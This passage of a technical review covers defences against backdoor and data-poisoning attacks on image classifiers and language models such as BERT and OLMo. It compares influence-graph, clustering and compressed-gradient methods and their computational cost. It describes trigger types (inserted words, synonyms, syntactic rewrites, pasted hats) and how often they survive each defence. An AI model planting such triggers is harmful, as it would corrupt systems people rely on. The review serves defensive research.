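| Semantic | 0.934 | 0.826 | 0.425 | 0.411 |
| Input-aware | 0.934 | 0.843 | 0.596 | 0.572 |
| Mixing | 0.934 | 0.755 | 0.362 | 0.347 |

The influence graph did much better than the other methods on the three harder attacks, but it did not stop any of them, since a trigger that still works 57% of the time is a usable backdoor.

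The text results were stronger. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, on two datasets, with 10% of each poisoned. SST-2 contains movie-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and AG News contains news articles in four categories. The simplest trigger was an inserted nonsense word such as "cf", and two others duplicated or deleted a random word. The semantic trigger replaced a word with a synonym, and the syntactic trigger rewrote the sentence in a fixed grammatical form. They also added two competing methods, ONION and BERTScore, which use a language model to look for words that don't fit the sentence.

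| Trigger | SST-2, no defence | SST-2, best rival | SST-2, agglomerative | AG News, no defence | AG News, best rival | AG News, agglomerative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | 0.986 | 0.079 | 0.045 | 0.954 | 0.063 | 0.028 |
| Duplicated word | 0.970 | 0.142 | 0.066 | 0.965 | 0.057 | 0.063 |
| Deleted word | 0.985 | 0.138 | 0.084 | 0.871 | 0.085 | 0.037 |
| Synonym | 0.984 | 0.681 | 0.167 | 0.943 | 0.695 | 0.128 |
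| Syntactic | 0.977 | 0.773 | 0.146 | 0.949 | 0.740 | 0.184 |

The syntactic result on SST-2 is the most impressive, because the poisoned sentences contain no odd word for a filter to catch. It is also a little surprising, because the word-level score was designed for triggers that are words. In a translation task with the syntactic trigger, the similarity between the output and the attacker's text fell from 98.5 to 28.5 on a scale of 0 to 100. With the best rival method, it was 72.

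Sun and colleagues conclude that agglomerative search was best in every text setting, but both word filters did slightly better on duplicated words in AG News.

The image results are hard to explain because influence functions missed nearly all the poisons in earlier tests in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, even with triggered images as targets. The graph may do better because it combines many weak signals. Suppose edges between poisons are, on average, a tenth of a standard deviation higher than other edges. A single edge would reveal little, but the average of 2,500 independent edges has a standard deviation 50 times smaller, so the same gap would be five standard deviations wide. Real edges are not independent, because an example with a large gradient tends to have large scores with all other examples, but averaging should still help.

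### What the tests assume and leave out

Sun and colleagues set the group size to the exact number of poisons, which was the biggest advantage they gave their method. Following earlier work, they also gave this number to the activation-based methods they compared against, but a real defender would not have it. When the poison fraction is unknown, they suggest tuning the group size on a development set. Ordinary accuracy can't guide that choice, so the tuning would need triggered examples with the attacker's label, and a defender who had those could use them to trace the poisons directly.

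On CIFAR-10, they removed 1.5 times as many images as they had poisoned. With 2,500 poisons among 50,000 images, that means removing 3,750, at least 1,250 of them clean. They report attack success but not precision, recall or clean accuracy, so it isn't clear how many poisons remained when the attack survived. They also don't describe how they approximated the inverse Hessian for networks of this size. They note that COSIN needs a target example but don't say which one they used.

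In the CIFAR-10 results, all four attacks have the same success rate without a defence, 0.934 with 5% of the data poisoned and 0.941 with 10%. Four different attacks would be unlikely to agree to three decimal places, so one measurement may have been copied across the rows by mistake.

The other oddity is in a test of different poison fractions, which Sun and colleagues say used SST-2. For the syntactic trigger at 10%, all seven figures match the main results for AG News. These include attack success of 0.949 without a defence and 0.184 with agglomerative search, compared with 0.977 and 0.146 in the main SST-2 results. The trend is encouraging, since attack success after the agglomerative defence rose only from 0.155 to 0.199 as the poison fraction went from 1% to 20%, but some or all of those rows may come from AG News.

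Sun and colleagues also argue that activations are unreliable when a network has fitted all its training data, because the last layer may then map every example with the same label to nearly the same point. The objection is fair, but influence functions also lose much of their signal in such networks.

### Do poisons support each other more than clean examples do?

The four-example model from the derivation of influence functions is a simple test of the assumption behind the graph. It has two clean examples, A and B, and two identical poisons. The table shows each example's influence on the score for another example's training label.

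| Pair | Influence in each direction | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | +0.174 and +0.174 | +0.174 |
| The two poisons | +0.165 and +0.165 | +0.165 |
| A clean example and a poison | −0.058 on the poison, −0.041 on the clean example | −0.050 |

The graph separates the two pairs perfectly, because edges within each pair are positive and edges between the pairs are negative. But the clean pair, A and B, has the stronger edge, so a defender who searches for the best group of two deletes A and B and keeps both poisons. Greedy and agglomerative search return the same pair.

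The search misses the poisons partly because the influence function, an approximation, underestimates the poisoned edge more than the clean one, though it underestimates both. After Rubinstein and Hopkins's correction, which is exact in this model, the clean edge is 0.239 and the poisoned edge is 0.260, so the search would pick the poisons.

With more copies of the poison, greedy search can miss the group made up entirely of poisons, even with the correction. With ten copies, the uncorrected edge between two poisons falls to 0.011, while the edge between A and B rises to 0.184. Greedy search for a group of ten then starts with A and B and fills the other eight places with poisons. The group of all ten poisons has a higher average, but the search can't reach it because it has already chosen A and B.

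The model is unusual in having so few clean examples. The next table adds copies of A and B.

| Clean examples | Poisons | Edge between clean examples | Edge between poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.174 | 0.165 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.073 | 0.187 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.005 | 0.213 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.184 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.006 | 0.016 |

When there are many copies of the clean examples, they mask one another as the poisons did. In this model, two poisons have the stronger edge once there are at least three clean examples, and ten poisons have it once there are at least twelve. Real attacks usually poison a small part of the data, so the assumption should hold for clean examples that share common features with thousands of others.

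It is less safe for rare features. Suppose two clean inputs have an unusual property, and their correct label goes against what the common features suggest. In the model, both would have features $(-1, 1)$ and label $+1$, the same as the poisons, so no calculation on those numbers could distinguish the clean pair from the planted one. Near-duplicates and small subgroups, such as the four children in the hospital dataset of Koh and Liang, could also have high influence on one another.

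### Hats, tennis balls and the strongest feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) also conclude from real images, in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, that a trigger is just another feature of the data, so every detector has to assume something about how triggers differ from other features. They built a backdoor on ImageNet by pasting hats onto pictures of cats without changing the labels. Adding a hat to a picture from another class then pushed the model towards "cat". The unaltered ImageNet images also contain a backdoor that nobody planted, since a model trained on them tends to answer "tennis ball" when a small tennis ball appears in the picture.

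They themselves assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as the average change in the model's output on examples with that feature when one more such example is added to the training set. An effective backdoor must be strong at some number of poisons, because the output on triggered inputs rises from low with no poisons to high with all of them.

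They estimate strength by retraining instead of using an influence function. For each test, they trained 100,000 models, each usually on a random half of CIFAR-10. For each training example, they then fitted a linear model that predicts the output on that example from which other examples were in the training set. The fitted weights form a table of pairwise influence much like the influence graph. Their search also needs a candidate group size, but it subtracts the average support that members receive from outside the group.

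That subtraction changes the answer in the original four-example model. Even with the uncorrected influence scores, the poisons now score slightly higher than the clean examples. Each poison gets 0.165 from the other poison and −0.058 from each clean example, a difference of 0.223. For a clean example, the difference between 0.174 and −0.041 is 0.215.

The exact search is again NP-hard, and a commercial solver took several days on a simplified version. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore start from a random group and keep swapping a member for a non-member as long as that improves the total. They do this 1,000 times for each of several group sizes, then rank the examples by how often they appear in the final groups, giving more weight to small groups. They can compute this ranking without knowing the number of poisons, but they still had to choose how many images to delete. They deleted 10%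 of the dataset in seven tests and 20% in the one where they knew more was needed.

The assumption held in seven of the eight tests. In the other, 5% of the images were poisoned, and a random half of the data contained so many poisons that one more made no difference, as in the earlier experiments with random subsets. Khaddaj and colleagues used the true list of poisons to check whether estimated strength could separate them from clean images. The area under the ROC curve was only 0.609 with half the data in each subset, but rose to 0.993 with 30%. A defender without the list would not have known to use smaller subsets.

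### Groups that learn only from themselves

A defender can also test whole groups of examples without scoring pairs. Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, assume that training on clean data does not improve the model's performance on poisons, and vice versa. To measure how well a group's examples support one another, they train on a random part of the group and measure the error on the whole group. They prove that, if the assumption holds, the smallest group with the lowest error contains only clean examples or only poisons.

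Finding that group exactly would again take too long, so their algorithm approximates it:

1. Train the model briefly on a random part of the current group, which at first is the whole dataset.
2. Compute the loss on every example in the dataset, and make the examples with the lowest losses the new group.
3. Repeat both steps while shrinking the group to a chosen size.
4. Set the final group aside, and start again on the remaining data.

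This produces several groups but does not show which are poisoned. Jin and colleagues use a vote to decide. They train a model on each group and test it on the others. They accept a group as clean if the models that classify most of it correctly were together trained on more than half of the data. The vote relies on most examples being clean. That majority is missing from the four-example model, where the clean and poisoned pairs are easy to separate but equal in size.

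Jin and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on images of German traffic signs. It reduced attack success to below 1% in 134 of 165 scenarios, and clean accuracy fell by no more than about 2 percentage points. Against the standard attack with wrong labels, it succeeded in 22 of 24 scenarios, compared with five for the next best defence.

Khaddaj and colleagues compared this method with their own and with activation clustering, which groups images by the network's internal activations. The table shows accuracy on images that contain the trigger, so a higher number means a weaker backdoor.

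| Attack on CIFAR-10 | No defence | Activation clustering | Jin and colleagues | Khaddaj and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% poisoned | 19.9% | 19.7% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Wrong labels, 5% poisoned | 12.9% | 12.9% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| Correct labels, altered pixels, 5% poisoned | 41.9% | 51.1% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Correct labels, trigger only, 10% poisoned | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

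Jin and colleagues' method did slightly better on the first three attacks, and across all eight tests it lowered clean accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. Khaddaj and colleagues' method lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points, partly because it deleted so many clean images, but it did clearly better in the last row. The poisons in that row were ordinary, correctly labelled images with a trigger added. Training on them probably helped the model with clean images of the same class and broke the assumption behind Jin and colleagues' method.

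Other attacks could break the assumption of a single strong trigger. In an all-to-all attack, the same trigger changes each class to a different wrong class, and in an untargeted attack, the attacker wants any wrong answer. *FLARE* (2024) reports that many detectors rely on triggers being easier to learn than ordinary features, which is often not true for these two attacks. These attacks would probably also weaken an influence graph. A triggered cat labelled "dog" and a triggered ship labelled "truck" train the model to give different answers to the same pattern, so the poisons may form several loose groups instead of one tight one.

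### Clustering examples by their effect on the parameters

In *Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) use influence without scoring pairs. They represent each training example by its estimated effect on the model's parameters, which is its position in what they call influence space. They then look for poisons by applying existing detection methods, or even simple statistics, to these positions instead of to activations.

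The parameter shift inside the influence function is already such a position. In the four-example model, the two clean examples share one position and the two poisons share another. The positions therefore separate the groups completely, but again don't show which group is poisoned.

Liu and colleagues measured separation in real networks with four statistics, including the silhouette score. The silhouette score compares an example's average distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group, and ranges from −1 to 1. On average, it was 122% higher in influence space than in activation space. Computing the score requires knowing which examples are poisons, so it measures how far apart the groups are, not how well a defender could find the poisons.

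The attack success rates are better evidence. Liu and colleagues report an average of 47.2% after detection with activations and 3.8% after detection in influence space, across three image datasets and eight attacks. The poor result for activations agrees with Khaddaj and colleagues' tests, where activation clustering left most of the backdoor in place. An average of 3.8% could still include one attack that often succeeds, but it is far below the 35% to 57% that the influence graph left on its three harder image attacks. The influence graph was tested on different attacks, so the figures are not directly comparable. Liu and colleagues' approach also needs only one position for each training example, while the influence graph needs an edge for every pair.

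## What does it cost to score a whole dataset?

Scoring every training example against one bad prediction takes about as much computation as a few extra passes through the training data. In tests published in 2022, this took between 43 minutes and eight hours on one Nvidia Tesla K80 GPU, for datasets of about 3,000 to 67,000 examples. Scoring all pairs of training examples takes far more computation. The published method for searching those scores for poisons is also slow, but a small change makes it fast, so computing the scores becomes the slowest step.

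### Gradients, solves and inner products

The computation required depends on the number of training examples (N), target inputs (Q), model parameters (P) and saved checkpoints (C). An influence function uses only the final weights but needs the inverse Hessian. TracIn avoids the Hessian but repeats its computation at every checkpoint.

| Step | Influence function | TracIn | Work each time |
|---|---|---|---|
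| Training gradient | N | N × C | One forward and one backward pass |
| Target gradient | Q | Q × C | One forward and one backward pass |
| Inverse-Hessian solve | Q | None | Often thousands of Hessian-vector products |
| Inner product | N × Q | N × Q × C | P multiplications and additions |

For 50,000 images, one target input and five checkpoints, TracIn therefore needs 250,005 gradients and 250,000 inner products. Counting the same way, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) report in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* that scoring one target from C checkpoints takes as many training gradients as C epochs of training. Scoring can take longer than those epochs, because training adds up the gradients of a whole batch, while influence scores need each example's own gradient.

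Gradients also take much more time and memory to compute than predictions. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (Ko, Kang and colleagues, 2024) found that for a vision transformer, a common type of image classifier, computing a gradient took up to 10.92 times as long as a prediction and used 5.36 times as much memory. Computing influence scores for a whole training set should therefore take much longer than measuring the model's accuracy on it.

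Using more checkpoints can be worth the extra compute. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested a version of TracIn that divides each gradient by its length, which adds almost nothing to the running time. On clean-label image poisons, its average AUPRC ranged from 0.60 to 0.84 across class pairs with the final checkpoint alone, and from 0.89 to 0.96 with all the checkpoints they used.

### Solving for the inverse Hessian without storing it

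The Hessian has $P$ rows and $P$ columns. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, has about 11 million parameters, so its Hessian has 121 trillion entries and would fill 484 TB at 4 bytes each. For a language model with 8 billion parameters, the Hessian would fill 128 million TB even at 2 bytes per entry. Computing and inverting the matrix would be just as impractical. According to Koh and Liang, forming it takes about $NP^2$ operations and inverting it takes about $P^3$, which is about $10^{21}$ for ResNet-18.

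Computing influence only requires the product of the inverse Hessian and the target gradient $v$. This product is the vector $u$ that solves $Hu = v$, where $H$ is the Hessian. A computer can find $u$ by repeatedly multiplying a guess by $H$ and using the error to correct the guess. Multiplying $H$ by a vector gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in that vector's direction. Automatic differentiation computes this for one training example without forming $H$, in time proportional to P, as it does for a gradient.

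The conjugate gradient method turns the equation into a minimisation problem:

$$H^{-1}v = \arg\min_u \; \tfrac12 u^\top H u - v^\top u$$

The slope of this expression is $Hu - v$, which is zero at the solution. Each iteration moves in a new direction that doesn't undo the progress of earlier iterations. In the earlier model with four training examples and two weights, the target gradient is $(-1, 1)$ and the method finishes in two iterations.

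| Iterations | Solution so far | Estimated effect of removing one poison | Estimated effect of removing one clean example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.167, 0.167) | −0.152 | +0.106 |
| 2 | (−0.091, 0.273) | −0.165 | +0.058 |

The first iteration only moves along the target gradient, so its scores rank the examples in the same order as gradient similarity. The second gives the exact influence-function values. In general, an exact answer takes as many iterations as there are parameters, but Koh and Liang note that fewer usually give a good approximation. Every iteration passes through the whole training set, so 100 iterations over 50,000 examples would take 5 million Hessian-vector products.

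LiSSA, which appeared earlier in the language-model tests, uses one randomly chosen training example per iteration:

$$u_0 = v, \qquad u_j = v + (I - H_{s_j})\,u_{j-1}$$

Here $H_{s_j}$ is the Hessian of the loss on the example drawn at iteration $j$, scaled so that its curvature never exceeds 1. If $u$ stops changing on average, then $u = v + (I-H)u$, which rearranges to $Hu = v$. The random draws make the answer noisy, so Koh and Liang average several runs.

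In a test with logistic regression on 55,000 MNIST images, ten runs of 5,000 iterations each gave accurate influence scores. Together they used 50,000 Hessian-vector products, fewer than one per training image, so the solve for one target takes about as much computation as another pass through the data. A single run was noisier but still identified the most influential images.

LiSSA can need more iterations on deep networks because their loss is nearly flat in some directions. If the scaled curvature in a direction is $h$, LiSSA reaches a fraction $1-(1-h)^{t+1}$ of the correct value in that direction after $t$ iterations. For $h = 0.001$, that is about 1% after ten iterations, the number used in the 2024 language-model tests, and 99% after 5,000.

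If the loss curves downwards, the calculation can diverge. With $h = -0.01$, each iteration multiplies the error by 1.01, so after 5,000 iterations the error is more than $10^{21}$ times larger. Damping prevents this and speeds up convergence in the flat directions, but heavy damping turns the influence function into gradient similarity. The defender has to choose the damping, the scaling, the number of iterations and the number of runs, and may have to repeat the solve to check that the answer is stable. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that one solve can take several hours and that existing methods generally work poorly on large models.

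### What a second target input costs

The training gradients don't depend on the target, so the defender can reuse them. Each new target requires its own gradient, solve and inner products.

Scoring a second target therefore takes much less computation with TracIn than with an influence function. With five checkpoints and stored training gradients, TracIn needs only five new gradients and another round of inner products. An influence function needs a new solve, which on Koh and Liang's figures takes about as many Hessian-vector products as there are training examples, so reusing the training gradients saves only about half of the work. Some approximations of the Hessian can be inverted once and the inverse reused for every target, which avoids the repeated solve.

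A defender who only needs the average influence on several targets can average the target gradients first and solve once. This adds no approximation, because the score is linear in the target gradient. Lin and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 images by their influence on the average loss over 20 triggered images, a ranking that needs one solve instead of 20. However, such a ranking doesn't show which training examples influenced which target.

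Stored gradients are useful only for the weights that produced them. Suppose the defender deletes the top suspects and retrains, as in the removal tests described earlier, but the bad prediction remains. Scoring the examples again then takes new training gradients and, for an influence function, a new solve. Hammoudeh and Lowd repeat this cycle until the target's prediction changes, and each round requires one training run and one full scoring run.

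### Storage

Each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so a stored set of gradients can be far larger than the training data. The sizes below are calculated, not measured.

| What the defender stores | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 gradients for 50,000 images | 11 million × 4 bytes × 50,000 | 2.2 TB |
| Gradients of an 8-billion-parameter model for a million examples | 8 billion × 2 bytes × 1 million | 16 PB (16,000 TB) |
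| Scores for all pairs of 50,000 examples | 50,000² × 4 bytes | 10 GB |
| Scores for all pairs of 939,343 examples | 939,343² × 4 bytes | 3.5 TB |

The gradient figures are for one checkpoint. Five checkpoints of ResNet-18 would need 11 TB.

With one target, the defender doesn't have to store the training gradients. They can keep the target gradient or the solved vector in memory, compute one training gradient at a time, take its inner product with that vector, and discard it. The target vector takes 44 MB for ResNet-18 and 16 GB for the 8-billion-parameter model.

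The same approach works for many targets if they are processed in blocks. Not counting the space the model itself needs, 80 GB of GPU memory holds about 1,800 ResNet-18 gradients, so using all 50,000 images as targets would take 28 passes through the training set. The same memory holds only five gradients of the 8-billion-parameter model, so a million targets would take 200,000 passes. At that size, the defender can't store the full gradients, and recomputing them would take too much compute. Fine-tuning with LoRA or compressing the gradients makes them much smaller.

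### Scoring all pairs

In all-pairs influence, every training example is also a target, so the number of targets (Q) equals the number of training examples (N). A dataset of 50,000 examples requires 2.5 billion scores, counting both directions of each pair and each example's influence on itself.

Ko and colleagues show that half of these scores are redundant when both gradients are taken from the loss. The influence function gives the same value when the two examples swap places because the Hessian is symmetric, and TracIn is symmetric too. The influence graph of Sun and colleagues can't use this shortcut because it combines the gradient of one example's loss with the gradient of another example's label score. It requires two gradients per example and a score in each direction for every pair, although the final graph has only one edge per pair.

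With gradient similarity, computing all 2.5 billion inner products for a model the size of ResNet-18 takes about $2.75 \times 10^{16}$ multiplications. A GPU that performs $10^{14}$ multiplications a second would finish in under five minutes, not counting the time to read the gradients from storage.

An influence function also needs 50,000 separate solves. If each takes 50,000 Hessian-vector products, the total is 2.5 billion products, each of which requires running the network forwards and backwards. Hammoudeh and Lowd mention another method, RelatIF, that needs one solve per training example. Its designers tested it only on training sets of a few hundred examples. Sun and colleagues applied their graph to CIFAR-10, so they probably used an approximation of the inverse Hessian that takes much less compute, but they don't describe one.

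Their word-level score for text takes even more computation. It measures how much training on one example changes the model's sensitivity to each word of another. Even after solving for the first example, the defender needs another derivative through the network for every ordered pair, rather than a simple inner product. AG News has 120,000 training articles, or 14.4 billion pairs. At 1,000 pairs a second, the scores alone would take 167 days. Sun and colleagues give neither running times nor hardware, so it isn't clear how they made this practical.

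### The cubic search and a faster version

Sun and colleagues say their main limitation is a different step, the search for the suspected group. They report that its running time is proportional to $\varepsilon N^3$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of poisoned examples, and warn that this becomes prohibitive for large datasets.

For greedy search, this limit is higher than necessary. The search adds one example at a time to the group. At each step, their algorithm takes every example outside the group and adds up all its edges to the current members. If the final group has $k = \varepsilon N$ members, the total number of additions is about

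$$\sum_{g=2}^{k-1} g\,(N-g) \;\approx\; \tfrac12\,\varepsilon^2 N^3.$$

With 5% of the data poisoned, this is a fortieth of $\varepsilon N^3$, but it still grows with the cube of the dataset's size.

Most of these additions repeat earlier work. When a new member joins, an outside example's total changes by only one edge. The defender can therefore keep a running sum for each outside example:

1. Start with the two examples joined by the strongest edge. For every other example, add its edges to these two and save the sum.
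2. Move the example with the largest sum into the group.
3. For each example still outside, add its edge to the new member to its saved sum.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the group has $k$ members.

This chooses the same group as the original search, apart from ties and rounding, because it compares the same sums. Each new member now takes at most N additions, so the total is about $\varepsilon N^2$. To find the first pair, the defender must check every edge once, which can be done while computing the scores.

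The table shows the search time with 5% of the data poisoned, assuming a billion additions a second. These times are arithmetic too.

| Training examples | Limit given by Sun and colleagues | Their greedy algorithm as written | With running sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1.7 hours | 2.5 minutes | 0.1 seconds |
| 939,343 | 480 days | 12 days | 43 seconds |

Running sums need very little memory, and each step reads only one row of the score table. For 939,343 examples, a row is less than 4 MB, so the 3.5 TB table can stay on disk.

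Agglomerative search, which builds groups of suspect examples by merging smaller groups, is harder to speed up. The published version compares every pair of groups before each merge. Building a group of 2,500 from 50,000 examples takes at least 2,499 merges and about 3 trillion comparisons, each requiring at least one operation.

The defender can save the total edge weight between each pair of groups. After a merge, the new group's total with any other group is the sum of the two old totals, and the scores of all other pairs stay the same. Keeping the candidate merges in a priority queue, a structure that quickly returns the largest value, reduces the time to roughly $N^2 \log N$. But this version updates entries throughout the table, so it works best when the whole table fits in memory, which is easy for 10 GB but not for 3.5 TB.

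With either improvement, the search takes much less time than computing the scores. A faster search would not make an influence graph practical if building it takes 50,000 separate inverse-Hessian solves.

### Measured running times

Hammoudeh and Lowd timed several methods on four poisoning attacks, using one K80 GPU, three processor cores and 48 GB of RAM. The image attacks used ResNet-9, and the text attack used RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters. The table gives the average time, in minutes, to score the whole training set for one target. "Shared" means they computed the training gradients once for several targets and divided the time among them.

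| Attack | Training examples | TracIn from checkpoints | TracIn from checkpoints, shared | Influence function | Representer Point Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | about 3,000 | 43 | 8 | 77 | 0.8 |
| Image backdoor | 10,000 | 154 | 25 | 105 | 2 |
| Clean-label image poisons | 25,000 | 404 | 35 | 261 | 3 |
| Text poisons | about 67,400 | 462 | 150 | 357 | 28 |

Checkpoint-based TracIn avoids the Hessian, but for a single target it was faster than the Hessian-based method only in the speech test. In the other three tests, processing the extra checkpoints took longer than the Hessian solve. Representer Point Selection was by far the fastest because it uses only the last layer, but it was the worst at finding the poisons.

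Sharing the training gradients made TracIn between 3 and 12 times faster per target. The speedup depended on how many target gradients fitted in GPU memory, which was 135 for the clean-label image attack but only five for the text attack. If the running time has a part shared by all targets and a part repeated for each one, we can estimate from these figures that the repeated part takes about 8% to 15% of the time for a single target. The estimate is rough because the standard deviation of the running times was as much as 41% of the average.

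Even with sharing, checking many predictions takes a long time. Hammoudeh and Lowd also use influence to find which test inputs an attacker has targeted, by looking for inputs with an unusual number of very influential training examples. They have to score every candidate, which they describe as the slowest part of their method. At the shared rate in the image backdoor test, checking 1,000 candidates would take 17 days on one K80.

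Using each of the 10,000 training images as a target would take about 170 days at the same rate, or two years with influence functions, which take 105 minutes per target. The targets are independent, so the work can easily be split across many GPUs, and Hammoudeh and Lowd expect newer GPUs with more memory to be considerably faster. The K80 times are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for estimating running times today.

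Newer papers don't always provide updated timings. In *DAUNCE*, Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025) still describe computing influence functions directly as expensive for large models. To avoid this, they trained 100 slightly altered copies of language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 20,000 fine-tuning examples and four Nvidia GH200 GPUs with 96 GB of memory each. They don't report how long this took.

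## Which shortcuts lower the cost, and what do they give up?

Most of these shortcuts save time on later target inputs. Storing compressed gradients makes each new target fast to score, but the defender still has to compute a gradient for every training example before tracing the first bad prediction. Using ordinary predictions instead of gradients also reduces the computation needed for that first trace. SimpleLoRIF, which combines several of these shortcuts, processed almost a million examples in about an hour, but it was tested on data that makes models less safe, not on planted triggers.

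EK-FAC and TRAK did poorly at finding planted poisons, while Concept Influence did well in one test on a very small language model. The main experiments with the other methods did not use planted poisons.

### A factored inverse Hessian

EK-FAC replaces the Hessian with a few much smaller matrices for each layer. In a linear layer, each token's contribution to the gradient is the product of two vectors: the layer's input activations, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. EK-FAC measures how the entries of each vector vary together, which gives a matrix $A$ for the inputs and a matrix $S$ for the output gradients. If the two vectors vary independently, the layer's part of the Hessian is the Kronecker product of $A$ and $S$, a large matrix containing every product of an entry of $A$ and an entry of $S$. To apply its inverse to a target gradient $V$, it is enough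 to invert the two small matrices:

$$H_\ell \approx A \otimes S, \qquad H_\ell^{-1}V \approx S^{-1}\,V A^{-1}$$

Here $V$ is the layer's target gradient, arranged as a table with one row per output and one column per input.

In GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, the largest layers inside the network connect 768 values to 3,072. Each has 2.4 million weights, so its part of the Hessian has 5.6 trillion entries, while $A$ and $S$ together have 10 million. The "E" in EK-FAC stands for an eigenvalue correction. It uses the measured size of the gradients along the main directions of $A$ and $S$ instead of the size that independence would imply. The method still leaves out curvature between layers.

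In 2023, Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic used EK-FAC to compute influence functions for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC's small matrices don't depend on the target, so a new target needs a few matrix multiplications instead of thousands of Hessian-vector products. But the full training gradients are usually too large to store, so the defender has to recompute them. According to *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic team compressed the target gradients so that more of them fitted in memory and could share each pass through the training data.

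On GPT-2 small, with 232,585 training passages, Li and colleagues took seven hours to prepare the EK-FAC matrices and another 20 to score 487 targets. Their implementation may account for part of the 20 hours, because with another method they computed and stored a compressed gradient for every passage in under half an hour.

EK-FAC makes the Hessian manageable, but the influence function that used it missed nearly all the poisons in the CIFAR-10 test with ten triggers.

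### Smaller stored gradients

A defender who expects many targets can store the training gradients in compressed form. TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which reduces millions of entries to a much shorter list. *Concept-TRAK* (2025), a paper on image generators, gives reuse across targets as the reason for this compression. Inner products between the compressed gradients are correct on average but noisy. With 1,024 entries, two gradients with a true cosine of zero typically get a cosine of about 0.03 or −0.03, so the noise can hide weak similarities between poisons.

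The random matrix can itself be very large. Compressing the gradient of one 768-by-3,072 layer to 36,864 entries takes a matrix with 87 billion entries. LoGRA instead compresses the activations and the output gradients separately, for example from 768 entries to 96 and from 3,072 to 384, and then multiplies them together. Its two random matrices have 1.3 million entries in total, and LoGRA never has to form the full gradient.

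The result is a table of 384 by 96 numbers for each training example and layer. LoRIF approximates this table by the product of one column and one row:

$$\tilde G_i \approx u_i v_i^\top$$

Approximating the table with a single column-and-row pair reduces storage from 36,864 numbers to 480. More pairs improve the approximation but take more space. Li and colleagues found that, for the same storage, keeping a single pair and making the table larger usually works better.

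LoRIF also shortens the curvature calculation. For compressed gradients with 147,456 entries, one layer's curvature matrix would fill more than 80 GB. LoRIF keeps only the $r$ directions in which the training gradients are largest and computes

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left[g_t^\top g_i - \sum_{j=1}^{r}\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\lambda+\sigma_j^2}\,(q_j^\top g_t)(q_j^\top g_i)\right].$$

Here $g_t$ and $g_i$ are the compressed gradients of the target and the training example, $q_j$ is one of the $r$ directions, $\sigma_j^2$ is the sum of the squared training gradients along $q_j$, and $\lambda$ is the damping. The first term is gradient similarity. The sum removes most of the similarity that comes from directions shared by many training examples.

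This correction could make poisons harder for a defender to find. Poisons with similar gradients increase $\sigma_j^2$ in their common direction and so lower one another's scores, as the copies did in the model with four training examples.

To measure the quality of the influence scores, Li and colleagues retrained GPT-2 small on 100 random halves of the data, five times for each half. They added up the scores of the examples in each half and computed the rank correlation between these totals and the retrained models' losses on the target. A correlation of 1 would mean the scores predicted the order of the losses perfectly.

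| Method | Storage | Preparation | Time for 487 targets | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 2.1 GiB | 7 hours | 20 hours | 0.394 |
| LoRIF, large | 511 GiB | 6 hours | 287 seconds | 0.343 |
| LoGRA | 575 GiB | 37 minutes | 211 seconds | 0.312 |
| LoRIF, small | 16.6 GiB | 48 minutes | 26 seconds | 0.207 |
| Gradient similarity, compressed | 575 GiB | not given | 210 seconds | 0.058 |
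| Representation similarity | 0.3 GiB | not given | 0.15 seconds | 0.010 |

LoGRA and gradient similarity used compressed gradients of the same size, but LoGRA's curvature term made its correlation more than five times as high.

However, a shortcut that predicts retraining well doesn't necessarily rank poisons highly. Representation similarity came last in this retraining test but far outperformed the EK-FAC influence function at finding poisons on CIFAR-10, although the two tests used different models and data.

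Li and colleagues also ran LoRIF on much larger models. For OLMo-3-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters and 2.2 million fine-tuning examples, it reduced storage from 1,639 GiB to 81 GiB and the time to score 1,000 targets from 782 seconds to 36. To check quality, they took one training step on the top-ranked examples, which raised the probability of the target response by 0.50%, compared with 0.55% for LoGRA. A larger version of LoRIF raised it by 0.99%, but needed 647 GiB of storage and 470 seconds per 1,000 targets.

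These savings apply only to later targets, because each method must first prepare the stored gradients. Preparation took about 68 hours on one Nvidia H200 GPU with LoGRA or the smaller version of LoRIF, and 72 hours with the larger version, so a defender investigating one bad prediction would wait about three days with either method. On OLMo-3-7B, the larger version of LoRIF makes up for its longer preparation only after about 46,000 targets. For the 70-billion-parameter model Apertus-70B and 3.8 million examples, preparation took 180 to 200 hours on two H200s.

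Keeping one column and one row also discards much of each gradient. On OLMo-3-7B, a single pair kept 31% to 39% of the squared length of the compressed gradients. In the ScienceQA poisons, for example, the part LoRIF keeps could come mostly from the ordinary explanation and lose the contribution of the wrong answer, although the experiments described here did not test this.

TRAK did poorly on known poisons in the earlier CIFAR-10 and Qwen3-8B tests. The comparisons between LoGRA and LoRIF used ordinary training data, so they don't show whether either method would do better.

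### Predictions instead of training gradients

Ko and colleagues make the first trace cheaper by reversing the question. They change the model slightly using the target input, then check which training examples the change affects. Their method, Forward-INF, has three steps:

1. Starting from the trained weights, take a few steps that raise the loss on the target input.
2. Compute the loss on every training example with the original weights and with the changed weights.
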